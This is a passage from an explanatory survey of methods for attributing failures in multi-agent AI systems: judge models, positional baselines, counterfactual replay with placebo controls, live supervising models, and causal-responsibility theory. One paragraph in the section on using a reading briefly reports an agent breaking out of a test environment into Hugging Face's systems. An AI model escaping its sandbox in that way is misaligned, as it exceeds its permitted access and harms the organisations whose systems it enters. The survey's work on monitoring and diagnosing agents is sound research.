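AgenTracer is a small model, with 8 billion parameters, that its developers trained to attribute failures. They created artificial training examples by making counterfactual changes to runs, so nobody had to label thousands of logs by hand. On Who&When, it named the right agent in about 64% of the runs in each group. Its step accuracy, shown in the table above, roughly matched that of the much larger Claude Sonnet 4. A developer diagnosing many runs could save a good deal of money with such a model, if what it learned from artificial failures also holds for real ones.

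Spectrum analysis looks for the responsible step by comparing failed runs with successful ones, so it doesn't need a judge. It comes from software testing, where engineers suspect the lines of code that run more often in failed tests than in successful ones. Rafi and colleagues cite a method that applies this to multi-agent systems. Suppose the shop has logs of 50 refunds, ten of which went wrong. If A opened only one policy document in nine of the ten failed runs but in eight of the 40 successful ones, that action is suspect. Reading the ticket isn't, because A does that in every run.

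The method needs many comparable runs, though, which an investigator of a one-off incident doesn't have. It also can't distinguish a cause from its consequences. A €40 payment would appear in the same nine failed runs and in even fewer successful ones, so it would look more suspicious than the choice of document.

### What a rule that reads nothing can achieve

A method gets credit when it names the labelled step, so if the labels tend to fall at the same position in a run, it can get credit without analysing the log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, October 2026) measured the size of this effect by scoring three positional rules, which always name the first, the middle and the last step respectively.

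The problem is most severe in their own collection, SILENT-Bench, a set of customer-service runs that ended without an error message. They could compute the labels for these runs instead of asking people for them, because a task in this environment counts as solved when the database ends up in the right state. After each database change the agent made, they checked whether the correct sequence of changes could still produce the right final state. The decisive step is the first change after which it couldn't.

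In most failures, no step makes the goal unreachable. Of 596 failed runs by one agent, only 66 (11%) contain a change that did so. The rest are omissions, which Naagarajan and Streif label at the point where the agent gave up, for example by handing over to a human. By construction, that point is at or near the end of the run, so a rule that always picks the last step does well. On three groups of runs by agents based on Llama models, it was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. In the 88% group, 14 of the 34 runs had only one step, which made the answer trivial.

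The figure of 67% to 96% applies only to those three groups. When Naagarajan and Streif tested only failures with a computed decisive step, the labels moved towards the middle of the run and the accuracy of the best positional rule fell nearly to chance. On the same airline tasks, the share of failures with such a step was 35% for a small Llama agent and 0% for a Mistral agent. In another environment, telecom support with GPT-4.1, it was 87%. How easy the labels are to guess can therefore depend on which agent produced the runs.

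To correct for this, Naagarajan and Streif subtract the accuracy of the best positional rule from the accuracy of the method:

L = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best positional rule

Suppose a collection has 50 failed runs, and the rule "always last" is right in 30 of them, or 60%. A judge that is right in 32 runs scores 64%, but its corrected score is only 4 points. On another 50 runs, the best positional rule is right in 5 and a second judge in 20. The second judge scores only 40%, but its corrected score is 30 points, and it is the one that evidently uses information from the log. Choosing the best rule on the same runs that test it would overstate its accuracy, so Naagarajan and Streif choose it on one random half of the runs, score it on the other half, and average over many such splits. They also test whether the difference between the judge and the rule could be due to chance,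 since the 4 points in the first example come from just two runs.

The table shows some of the results. The fourth column gives the accuracy of a method that uses the run's content. For the Llama agents, this method picks the step at which the model's internal activity differs most from its activity in successful runs. Rounding can make corrected scores differ by a point from the result of the subtraction.

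| Runs | Failures | Best positional rule | Method tested | Corrected score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, airline | 34 | Last, 88% | 53% | −35 |
| Llama 8B, retail | 110 | Last, 96% | 12% | −85 |
| Llama 70B, airline | 39 | Last, 67% | 31% | −36 |
| Qwen 7B, airline | 47 | Last, 15% | 32% | +17 |
| Who&When, Captain-Agent | 126 | First, 16% | 30% | +14 |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | 58 | Last, 12% | 17% | +5 |

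The large negative scores make the methods look worse than they are. A GPT-4o judge also did worse than "always last" on the Llama runs, mostly because it named an early cause where the label marks the point of giving up. A second judge, based on a Mistral model, was right in 41% of the Llama 8B airline runs. When Naagarajan and Streif told it that the point of giving up counts as decisive for an omission, its accuracy rose to 85%. Before that, the judge had been using a different definition of the decisive step, arguably a more useful one, since a developer seldom needs help finding the end of a log. Naagarajan and Streif caution that the results on these groups of runs don't prove that attribution methods lack skill.

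The positive scores in the table are also weaker than they look. None of the methods the two ran on agent logs beat its positional rule by a statistically significant margin after correcting for the number of comparisons. One published method, run with its official code on Who&When, scored 15.1%, slightly below the 15.9% scored by the "always first" rule.

Some published systems nevertheless beat the three positional rules by a wide margin. RAFFLES, the best system in the audit, reports 51.6% accuracy on the Captain-Agent runs, more than three times that of "always first". On the same runs, the best results for FALAT and AgenTracer are about 30 and 21 points above "always first". Zhang and colleagues put a random guess at 19% here, which is more accurate than "always first", but the three systems are still 18 to 33 points ahead of it. On the Magentic-One runs, the margins over the positional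 rules are smaller, at about 17 points for FALAT and 9 for AgenTracer, and the original 2025 result of 8.8% was below the 12% of "always last".

### When the error gives itself away

Human labels are expensive, and Who&When has only 184 of them. Its successor, Who&When Pro, has more than 12,000 runs because it produces failures on purpose. It takes an agent's run, adds an instruction to the prompt at one step that makes the agent commit a specified kind of error, and lets the run continue. The faulty step is known in advance, so nobody has to identify it afterward. However, these induced errors may look different from the ones agents make by themselves.

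Xu and Gao (2026) argue in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, the second audit of October 2026, that locating an error should require comparing steps. For example, an agent in a simulated household declares that it has accounted for a book and can now put it on the sofa. This is a mistake only because the agent had found the drawer empty in the previous step. To test this argument, Xu and Gao built a classifier that can't compare steps. It scores each step based only on the words in that step, without access to the task or the rest of the run, and selects the step with the highest score as the error.

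On 311 runs of ALFAgent, the household agent in Who&When Pro, this classifier found the injected error every time. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found it in 58.8% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2%. On 3,276 runs of a second system, the classifier was right 95.2% of the time. In Who&When Pro, a step's position alone is also often enough to identify the error. For each of the eight text-based systems, Xu and Gao guessed either the last step or the one before it, whichever was right more often. These guesses were correct in 51.4% of 6,257 runs overall, but almost never for ALFAgent.

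Xu and Gao can't say whether the word classifier succeeds because the injection leaves traces in the agent's wording that a natural error would lack, or because some errors are plain enough to recognise on their own. In one run, for example, the agent had to find a cellphone and reasoned that a CD is functionally "the same kind of small handheld media device". A careful reader would be suspicious of that step without seeing any other. Either way, a high score on these runs is not evidence that a judge can follow an error through a log.

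ALFAgent's logs contain a second clue. The agent's reasoning stops immediately after the injected error, because the continued part of the run has none. Choosing the last step with any reasoning therefore gives the right answer in 310 of the 311 runs. To test whether judges exploit this, Xu and Gao added harmless reasoning about the task to all the later steps. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9, so neither had relied much on the clue. Models that Xu and Gao had trained on the benchmark's own labels had scored 99.7% to 100%, far above GPT-4.1, even though the smallest had only 1.5 billion parameters. With the added reasoning, these models lost between 31 and 99 points.

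The same fault could arise in any small model trained on artificial failures, as AgenTracer was, though this finding doesn't show that AgenTracer has it. AgenTracer's results on Who&When come from failures that nobody injected, where a clue of this kind would not help. But a developer would learn very little from a high score on runs produced in the same way as the training data.

The AFTraj collection contains both artificial and natural failures, so the two can be compared directly. The judge follows each run as it unfolds and has to raise an alarm and name the faulty turn. GPT-4.1 and a classifier that reads only the words of the current turn were each right in 82 of 163 cases, but mostly in different ones.

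| | Injected errors (108) | Natural failures (55) | All (163) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reading one turn | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |

The tie depends on the collection's mix of natural and injected failures. GPT-4.1 would have won clearly if more of the failures had been natural, and lost if fewer had been. Part of the difference may come from the subject matter, since all the coding failures are injected and most of the natural failures come from other tasks. Still, operators deal with natural failures, and GPT-4.1, which reads the whole run, was far ahead on these.

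The choice of score can also hide the difference between a model and a simple rule. In Aegis, the third collection that Xu and Gao examined, the judge must name every faulty agent in a conversation. On the usual measure, which gives partial credit, a rule that blames every agent scored 49.2% and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When only a completely correct list counted, the rule scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

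### How an operator can use a reading

Even the better methods miss the labelled step in at least half of the Who&When runs, so an operator shouldn't change an agent based on a judge's answer alone. The answers are still useful because they are cheap to get. Annotators took 20 to 24 minutes to label each AgentRx run, while GPT-5's attempt cost 5 cents per run. A developer with a thousand failed runs can have a model read them all, then examine a few closely.

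Reading the log is also the only method that works when a run can't be repeated, whether because the payment has gone out, the website has changed or only the log remains. In 2026, an agent driven by OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody would want to repeat the break-in to find its cause. Raj and colleagues note that the investigators had to reconstruct it from more than 70,000 messages and files, and that repeated passes uncovered evidence that earlier ones had missed.

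An answer that is a few steps off can still save time. On the Magentic-One runs, which can exceed 100 steps, FALAT came within five steps of the labelled step in 43% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. Evidence for the answer also helps. If AgentRx reports that an agent miscounted the T-shirts, the developer can count them instead of trusting the judge.

Zhang and colleagues suggest adding up the answers over many runs, so that individual errors matter less. For Magentic-One, all three of their procedures correctly identified the browsing agent as most often responsible. That is encouraging, but always blaming the browsing agent would have given the same result, so the corrected score would be worth calculating for agents too.

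For a single run, the judge's answer is best treated as a hypothesis. If a judge identifies step 3 of the refund run as responsible, the developer can open the policy and confirm that it is out of date. But she can't determine from the log whether A would have proposed €20 after reading the current policy, because A never read it.

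## Testing a suspected cause by re-running the agent

A developer who suspects step 3 of the refund run can test it with counterfactual replay. She restores the shop's systems to their state just before that step, makes A open the current policy, and lets both agents continue as normal. If the customer now receives €20, A's choice of document may well have been responsible. But the agents act partly at random, so they might also have succeeded on a second try without her help. She therefore has to find out how often they recover when she restarts them and changes nothing.

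### How a replay works

Canale and Soulis built both halves of this test into ReplayRCA, a benchmark for models that diagnose failed runs. The procedure has five steps:

1. Restore the environment and the agent's conversation to their state just before step t.
2. Carry out a replacement action a′ instead of the agent's original action aₜ, and show the agent the result.
3. Let the same agent, with the same model and settings, continue until it finishes.
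4. Repeat this k times and count the successes.
5. Do the same again with the original action aₜ in place of a′.

The fifth step is the placebo replay. The difference between the two success rates is the causal repair:

ρ̂(t, a′) = (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

Yⱼ is 1 if the j-th continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails. Canale and Soulis use five continuations for each half and give the result in percentage points. Suppose A opens the current policy at step 3 and four of five continuations end in a refund of €20. If one of the five placebo continuations also ends in that refund, perhaps because B happens to check the amount that time, the causal repair is 80 − 20 = 60 points.

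One of their runs shows why the placebo matters. It is the run with the faulty email mentioned earlier, in which a back-office agent handles a complaint about late deliveries. The agent issued a last refund of €2.66 at step 42, emailed the customer at step 43 and declared the task finished at step 44. An automatic check found only one fault, a missing or incomplete email. Thirteen models each proposed a repair:

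| Step | Replacement | Models | Success with replacement | Success with original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | A new email | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| 43 | A new email | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up one order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up another order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| 42 | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

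The proposals at steps 42 and 43 are one step apart, but their scores differ by up to 140 points. The check compares refunds to the cent and had found nothing wrong with them, so €2.66 was evidently correct, and the larger refund made success impossible. When the agent repeated its original refund, it succeeded three times out of five, presumably because it then wrote a new email that was sometimes complete. A useless but harmless change at step 42 would therefore have appeared to repair the run 60% of the time. (With five continuations, the difference between 4 of 5 and 5 of 5 could easily be chance.)

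Each test takes ten continuations, so testing every step of a 66-step run would take 660. It is more practical to have a judge read the log first and then replay only the few steps it suspects.

### How well current models repair failures

The ReplayRCA runs take place in a simulated back office for an online shop, with orders, refunds, documents and stock. A program compares the final state with the expected one, so the score doesn't depend on human labels or a judge. Canale and Soulis collected failures from small models and kept only systematic ones, where the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and at least four of five placebo replays from its first irreversible action. This left 62 failed runs with an average of 66 steps.

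Each of 13 models read the complete runs and proposed one replacement action per run. The models were told that the runs had failed, but not why. The software discarded any explanation attached to an action, so a model couldn't use it to give the agent instructions.

Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair, at +51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at +32.3. The order of the models means little, because none of the 78 pairwise differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their full reasoning effort, and Haiku gained 15.2 points when Canale and Soulis raised it. The results show more clearly that even the best models repaired only about half of the failures. For five of the runs, none of the 13 models produced a repair.

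Some failures were much easier to repair than others. The average causal repair across the models was +73.5 points for runs that lacked both an email and a refund, but only +13.4 for runs with three or more kinds of fault. This difference would be expected if a single action can rarely correct several mistakes.

As a baseline, Canale and Soulis replayed the agent's own action at a random step. After this placebo, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time, so without the comparison a worthless diagnosis could appear to repair more than a quarter of the failures. The placebo succeeded less often at the steps the models chose, between 0% and 19% of the time depending on how far into the run the step was. This is probably because those steps often contained the mistake itself, so replaying the action repeated it. Restarting from a harmless earlier step gives the agent a new chance to avoid the mistake.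 A placebo at any step other than the diagnosed one would therefore give the wrong baseline.

Always naming the last step beats judges on some labelled collections, but it works less well when the agent is re-run. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to intervene at the last step, while leaving it free to choose the action, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1. It still repaired a fair number of runs because some lacked only a final action.

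### Explaining a failure and preventing it

Supervising a live run is harder than investigating a failed one, because the supervisor doesn't know whether the run will fail. Canale and Soulis also tested live supervision. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, a supervising model saw the run so far and the agent's next action. It could let the agent proceed or replace the action, but could intervene only once per run. They mixed the 62 failed runs with 25 successful ones so that false alarms would count too.

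Four models did both jobs, and their causal repair on the 62 failed runs can be compared directly:

| Model | Diagnosis afterwards | Live intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 |

Only the gap for GPT-6.1 Sol is statistically significant. The restriction to irreversible actions doesn't seem to explain it, since Sol could also have intervened live at 90% of the steps it named afterwards. Sol tended to intervene too early. In 81% of its live interventions on these runs, it made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, and left the later decision to the agent, which could repeat the same mistake. The other supervisors did this in fewer than half of theirs.

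A fifth supervisor, the small open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reached +43.5 on the failed runs, well above Sol. Choosing a live supervisor by how well it explains past failures could therefore be a mistake, although this evidence comes from a single model.

False alarms ranged from one to eight among the 25 successful runs, and they did almost no harm because the agent usually completed the task anyway. They might do more harm in a system where a wrong intervention could cause damage.

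All these results come from one simulated environment, and 41 of the 62 failures come from one small agent. When Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, 210 attempts produced only three systematic failures, and the agent recovered in at least 60% of the placebo replays for each one. It is unknown how well models could repair the failures of stronger agents. The selection also excludes runs that failed mainly through bad luck, and such runs were probably common among the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested.

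### Replay as a way of finding the cause

ReplayRCA grades diagnoses produced elsewhere, but other systems use replay to produce a diagnosis or check their own. In an early example, *AgenTracer* (2025) replaced agents' actions with corrections from an oracle that had access to the right answer, to find the decisive steps for its training data.

DoVer, a system by Ma and colleagues, tests whether a suspected step caused a failure. It splits a long run at each point where the agents made a new plan, and a language model identifies a suspect step in each part. DoVer then edits the plan, or the orchestrator's instruction to another agent, and lets the agents continue from there. On Magentic-One runs, this turned 18% of failures into successes on one set of tasks and 28% on another. It also confirmed or ruled out between 30% and 60% of the suspected causes. The rest remained undecided, since a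 failed continuation rules out a suspected cause only if the agents followed the edited instruction.

*CausalFlow* (2026) takes a step and has a language model write K small corrections for it. After each correction, it re-executes the rest of the run. The step's causal responsibility score is

CRS(sᵢ) = max over k = 1, …, K of 1[the run succeeds with correction k]

The score is 1 if any of the corrections leads to success and 0 otherwise.

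REFLECT inserts a repair message into the recorded conversation, rather than changing an action, and lets the agent continue (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026, *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*). If the message hints at the solution, the agent's success doesn't show that the step was at fault, so REFLECT also tries placebo messages and messages at the wrong step.

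Causal Agent Replay needs no correction at all. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, holds everything before a step fixed and has the same model make the decision again, many times. If the failure becomes less frequent, the outcome was still open at that step. (The tool can also force a particular action, alter a tool's result, edit the conversation or swap the model.)

Redrawing one decision also redraws every later one, which complicates the test. If A opens the outdated policy half the time, redrawing step 1, where A only reads the ticket, lowers the failure rate from 100% to about 50% because A chooses a document again at step 3. Redrawing step 3 has the same effect, but redrawing step 4 changes little because A has already read the outdated policy. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which redrawing still has a statistically clear effect, called the point of commitment, which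 is step 3 in this example.

The point of commitment can depend on the number of replays, though. If B checks one proposal in 20, a few replays will probably miss the effect at step 5, but several hundred would reveal it and move the point of commitment there. Shah tested the method on two small artificial models with known causes. In one, the middle of three steps decided the outcome, and the method correctly identified that step. This is a useful check of the calculation but provides little evidence about how the method works on real agents.

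### A repair or a lucky second try

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, asked how many apparent repairs are just lucky reruns. They collected 536 failed runs by three multi-agent systems on web tasks and built a tool called SymTrace to replay them. SymTrace records every result that the models and tools return. For a replay, it restarts the system, checks that each request matches the recorded one, and returns the recorded result. At the chosen step it adds a repair instruction, after which the models and tools respond live.

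Keeping the beginning of the run fixed made failures easier to reproduce. The same failure recurred in 80.8% of SymTrace's replays, compared with 68.0% of complete reruns. Most replays kept only two or three recorded events. When a replay kept nine or more, the recurrence rate was about 26 percentage points higher than with a complete rerun. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, so these rates are approximate.

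Luan and colleagues then compared several ways of repairing the runs:

| Attempted repair | Tries allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Start again from the beginning | 3 | 6.9% |
| Start again after reflecting on the failed answer | 3 | 4.3% |
| Start again with advice from a critic | 3 | 3.7% |
| Replay from the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Replay from a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Replay from a suspicious step with a matching instruction | 1 | 20.1% |

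Reflection and advice did no better than starting again. Replaying from the suspected step worked best. It did better than replaying from a random step, so restarting mid-run isn't enough to explain its success. But the targeted replay also included an instruction written for the symptom, which the controls lacked. As Luan and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment can't separate the benefit of finding the right step from the benefit of giving a good instruction.

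Rates of unaided recovery also differ greatly between studies. Starting over rescued 6.9% of these failures within three tries, while in ReplayRCA, restarting from a random step succeeded 27.7% of the time. A developer therefore has to measure the rate for her own agent and task.

The methods differ in how they guard against luck:

| Method | What it changes | How it guards against luck |
|---|---|---|
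| DoVer | The plan or an instruction | Requires success in two of three replays |
| CausalFlow | One step | Its score has no safeguard |
| REFLECT | Adds a message | Placebo messages and wrong steps |
| Causal Agent Replay | Usually redraws one decision | Many replays, with confidence intervals |
| SymTrace | Adds an instruction at one step | Complete reruns, and replays from random and last steps |
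| ReplayRCA | One action | Placebo replay at the same step |

*Repairs for Whom?* (Liao and Liang, 2026) describes DoVer's rule. The choice of rule affects how often a useless correction passes. Suppose an agent recovers unaided in 20% of restarts and every proposed correction is useless. A correction would then pass a two-out-of-three rule about 10% of the time. If three corrections were replayed once each, at least one would succeed 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), and CausalFlow would then give a harmless step the full score of 1.

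Even a rerun that passes the benchmark may not fix the original fault. One of Luan and colleagues' tasks asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The original run failed to obtain the weather records, and so did a complete rerun. The benchmark still accepted the rerun's answer of 30%, which the system said it had based on general historical patterns.

### Checking that the restored state is the same

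A replay is informative only if the restored state matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that researchers should measure this match instead of assuming it. They call the result a replay certificate, which records how often a continuation from the restored state agrees with a reference run.

Their experiment used 24 saved states in a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. A fixed script replaced the language model, so no differences could come from the model. They restored five copies of each state and compared the continuations with one another and with the original live run.

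| Comparison | States that differed, 5% tool failures | States that differed, 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copies with the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| The same, after also restoring the random stream | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The saved files were identical, but they omitted the position of the random number generator. The live run had already used some of the generator's numbers, while each restored copy started from the first, so the copies were all wrong in the same way. A developer who only checks that her restored copies agree with one another would miss the problem. To catch it, she would have to compare them with the live run, or with a run rebuilt by repeating every recorded action from the start.

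The final result was the same in every comparison because the script kept retrying failed tools until they worked. A language model might give up or try something else after a failed call, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test this. Their experiment shows that a faulty restoration can go unnoticed, but not that one has led to a wrong diagnosis.

According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, none of DoVer, REFLECT, Causal Agent Replay and CausalFlow reports a measurement of this kind. They don't discuss ReplayRCA, which avoids much of the problem. Its environment has no randomness, and its software rebuilds each state by repeating the recorded actions and checking that every observation matches the recorded one byte for byte.

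Hosted models can respond differently to identical requests. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated requests to one hosted model with the same seed, and none of the four repeated responses matched the original. On a server they controlled, all 34 matched. Four comparisons are very few, but other evidence also shows that hosted models vary in this way. A developer therefore can't say exactly what would have happened in one particular run. She can still test whether a correction raises the success rate if she repeats both the correction and the placebo often enough.

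### Actions that nobody can undo

To re-run the agent in the refund case, the developer needs a copy of the shop's database and a stand-in for the payment service, because she can't take back the €40. Shah used simulated tools in his demonstrations and did not cover real tools with side effects.

Recorded results solve only part of this problem. SymTrace can return the recorded result of a search that A made in the original run. But if A now opens the current policy for the first time, the log contains no result to return, and the test needs a working copy of the policy system. Outside services may also respond differently during the replay. In one of Luan and colleagues' runs, Wikipedia originally returned the requested data but refused the same request during the replay because it had received too many requests.

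### An effective repair need not be the original cause

In an example from Canale and Soulis, an agent skips a policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the amount could rescue the run. ReplayRCA accepts either step as the answer, while a rule requiring the earliest mistake accepts only step 5. The choice of step may not matter to an operator who wants to rescue similar runs, but a correction at step 40 explains very little to a developer who wants to know why the agent skips policies.

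A failed repair is also only weak evidence that a step was harmless, because the replacement may have been poor or the run may have contained another mistake. In the example with the wrong account number and the outdated policy, a developer who tested each correction separately could wrongly conclude that both steps were harmless.

### Repairs depend on the agent that carries them out

In ReplayRCA, the agent that failed also carries out the repair. It can be tempting to use a stronger model instead, or to save money with a single replay at temperature zero. Liao and Liang measured what such substitutes cost. Their measure, net gain, is causal repair with the agent made explicit:

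Rₑ(r) = pₑ(hₜ, a′) − pₑ(hₜ, aₜ)

Here r is the repair, hₜ is the history before step t, and pₑ is the probability of success when agent e continues. A different agent can change both terms.

In their main experiment, Liao and Liang took 60 failed runs of a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, in a simulated household. They prepared about six possible actions at each of three steps and let both the small agent and the larger Qwen2.5-14B continue from each action. They then chose the repair that gave the best results with each model and tested both choices on further runs of the small agent.

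Repairs selected using the larger model's replays raised the small agent's chance of success by 25 percentage points less than repairs selected using the small agent's own replays. This shortfall was about 36% of the benefit of choosing carefully over choosing at random. More replays by the larger model did not solve the problem, since 20 per repair were about as useful as one by the small agent. Using a single replay at temperature zero also led to worse choices, with losses of 8 to 13 points across the two agents that Liao and Liang tested in the household, partly because an agent that always picks the most likely token tends to repeat its mistakes.

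In one run from a separate set, going to the fridge was the best repair for both models, but at different steps. It helped the smaller model most at the very beginning. The larger model already succeeded from there without help, so the repair added nothing at that point and helped most at step 20. To check that such differences were not just noise, Liao and Liang ran new replays of 37 cases in which different repairs had worked best for the two models. On average, each model still did better with the repair that had worked best for it before.

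The larger model and the small agent agreed more about which action to take than about the step at which to take it. At a given step in the household, both usually favoured the same action. In the separate set of runs, however, they agreed on the best step only 32% of the time, compared with 62% between two halves of the small agent's own replays. The step that replay identifies therefore depends partly on which agent continues the run.

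These experiments used text environments and small open models, and the losses varied. In simulated customer service, using a substitute lost only 3 points, but choosing carefully gained only 10 points there. Replaying the small agent itself remedies the loss and needs few replays. In the household environment, selecting with three of its replays per repair lost only 2 points compared with using five.

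The same problem affects changes that a developer makes permanently. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) gave the stronger model GPT-5.6-sol a set of instructions optimised for the small model Qwen3.5-9B. On one question-answering test, the stronger model's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 13.6%. Its responses still contained the correct answer 74% of the time, but the instructions made it fill the answer field with a worksheet.

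Even updating an agent can make an old diagnosis obsolete. Liao and Liang trained the small household agent on repairs that had worked for it. Afterwards, it no longer needed a repair at 73% to 82% of the steps where it had needed one. Repairs selected by replaying the updated agent also lowered the older version's performance by 55 to 60 points. If the shop moves its refund agents to a new model, the developer should first replay the old failures without any correction to see which still occur.

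## Dividing responsibility among several agents

A developer who corrects one step of a failed run and replays it is applying the but-for test, which lawyers also use. Under this test, an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. B's approval of the €40 refund counts as a cause if A would not have found another way to pay. However, when several agents contribute to a failure, the test may identify no cause. Even when it works, it does not measure how much each agent contributed.

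### Where the but-for test fails

Suppose the shop adds a second reviewer, agent C, and pays a refund if either reviewer approves it. A proposes €40 again, and both B and C approve. If either had refused, the other's approval would still have released the money, so neither approval passes the but-for test, although the shop would have kept its money if both had refused. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The failure of the run with the misread account number and the outdated policy was also overdetermined, because either mistake was enough to cause it.

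The test also fails when one act causes the outcome before another can, which philosophers call preemption. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Her throw therefore fails the but-for test, although she plainly broke the bottle. The same thing could happen in the shop if its software paid on the first approval and ignored any later one.

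### Structural causal models and actual causes

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl deal with these cases by writing down how the outcome depends on each act. Their structural causal models consist of variables and equations. Let b be 1 if B approves and 0 if not, let c be the same for C, and let p be 1 if the shop pays. Then

p = max(b, c)

Factors outside the model, such as the random draws behind each approval, determine b and c. The values of these factors in a particular run are its context. To see what would have happened if B had refused, we set b to 0, keep the context and the other equations unchanged, and recalculate p. Since c is still 1, p is still 1.

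Halpern and Pearl count an act as a cause if the outcome depends on it once certain other things are held fixed. It is hard to decide which things may be held fixed, and at what values. Their original definition, from 2001, allows some values that never occurred. We can suppose that C refused, in which case B's approval decides whether the shop pays, so B's approval is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is C's. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) proposes a stricter definition that allows only values that actually occurred.

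Formally, take a model M, a context u and an outcome φ. In the 2015 version, X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

1. X = x and φ both occurred.
2. There is a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and an alternative value x′, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. In words, φ would not have occurred if X had been x′ while W kept its actual values.
3. No smaller part of X satisfies the first two conditions.

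X can stand for one act or several together. If W is empty, the second condition is simply the but-for test.

Holding c at its actual value of 1 does not make reviewer B's approval matter. Only changing both approvals prevents the payment, so the two together are the cause, and each is "part of a cause". If the shop instead required both approvals, p would equal min(b, c), and each approval would be a cause by itself. The original definition calls each approval a cause in both situations, but Halpern's version does so only when both are required. The difference matters to a developer, who has to correct both reviewers if either approval is enough, but only one if both are required.

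The bottle example requires a more detailed model, with variables for whether each stone hits. Billy's stone hits only if he throws and Suzy's stone has not already hit. Suzy's stone hit first, so Billy's did not hit. If we hold fixed that Billy's stone did not hit and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle does not break, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle breaks whether or not he throws. A model that records only who threw would treat the two throws alike. Similarly, a developer whose log omits the order of the approvals could not tell which reviewer's approval released the money.

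Halpern's stricter definition avoids some strange results. Suppose one candidate beats another by 17 votes to 2. If we add a third candidate who receives no votes, the original definition counts the two people who voted for the second candidate as causes of the winner's victory. This is because, if eight of the winner's supporters had switched to the third candidate, a switch by either of those two people would have produced a tie.

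The stricter version has difficulties too. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a cup of coffee, and an assassin then adds poison only because the antidote is there. This version counts the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, although the victim would not have been in danger without it. Halpern had already argued in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) that the equations must be combined with assumptions about what normally happens. In the 2015 paper, he also concedes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is right, only that it is useful.

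### How responsible each agent was

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the original definition into a measure. Let k be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. The act's degree of responsibility is then

1 / (k + 1)

and it is 0 if the act is not a cause. For each of the two reviewers, k is 1, because the other reviewer would have to refuse first. Each is therefore responsible to degree 1/2. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to change sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. With a 6–5 result, each of the six winning votes is already decisive and has degree 1.

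In cases like these, k is the number of other faults a developer must correct before correcting this one makes a difference. An agent can behave badly and still have a low degree of responsibility. If three careless reviewers could each release the money alone and all did, each would have a degree of 1/3, while a single careless reviewer would have a degree of 1.

*AUDITA* (2026), which applies these degrees to messages between autonomous agents, points out that they are not shares of a total. In the 6–5 election, they add up to 6. They also do not measure an agent's weight. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), one voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls a single vote. If voters may split their votes, the second voter still has degree 1/2, because the first could split the thousand evenly, which would make the single vote decisive. Using these numbers to divide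 the shop's €20 loss would therefore be a mistake.

The degree of responsibility also depends on the model. In the detailed model of the bottle, Suzy's degree is 1, because her throw is decisive if we hold fixed that Billy's stone did not hit. But holding that fixed means imagining that Billy throws with perfect aim at an intact bottle and misses. If we rule that out as unreasonable, we must remove Billy's throw before Suzy's becomes decisive, and her degree falls to 1/2.

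### Agents that act in sequence

Unlike voters, who act once and at the same time, agents respond to one another over many steps, and each sees only part of the situation. Researchers describe such a system as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) converts these processes into structural causal models by treating each random event as a fixed function of the circumstances and a noise value. An investigator can then keep the noise values from the original run, change an action and calculate what would have followed.

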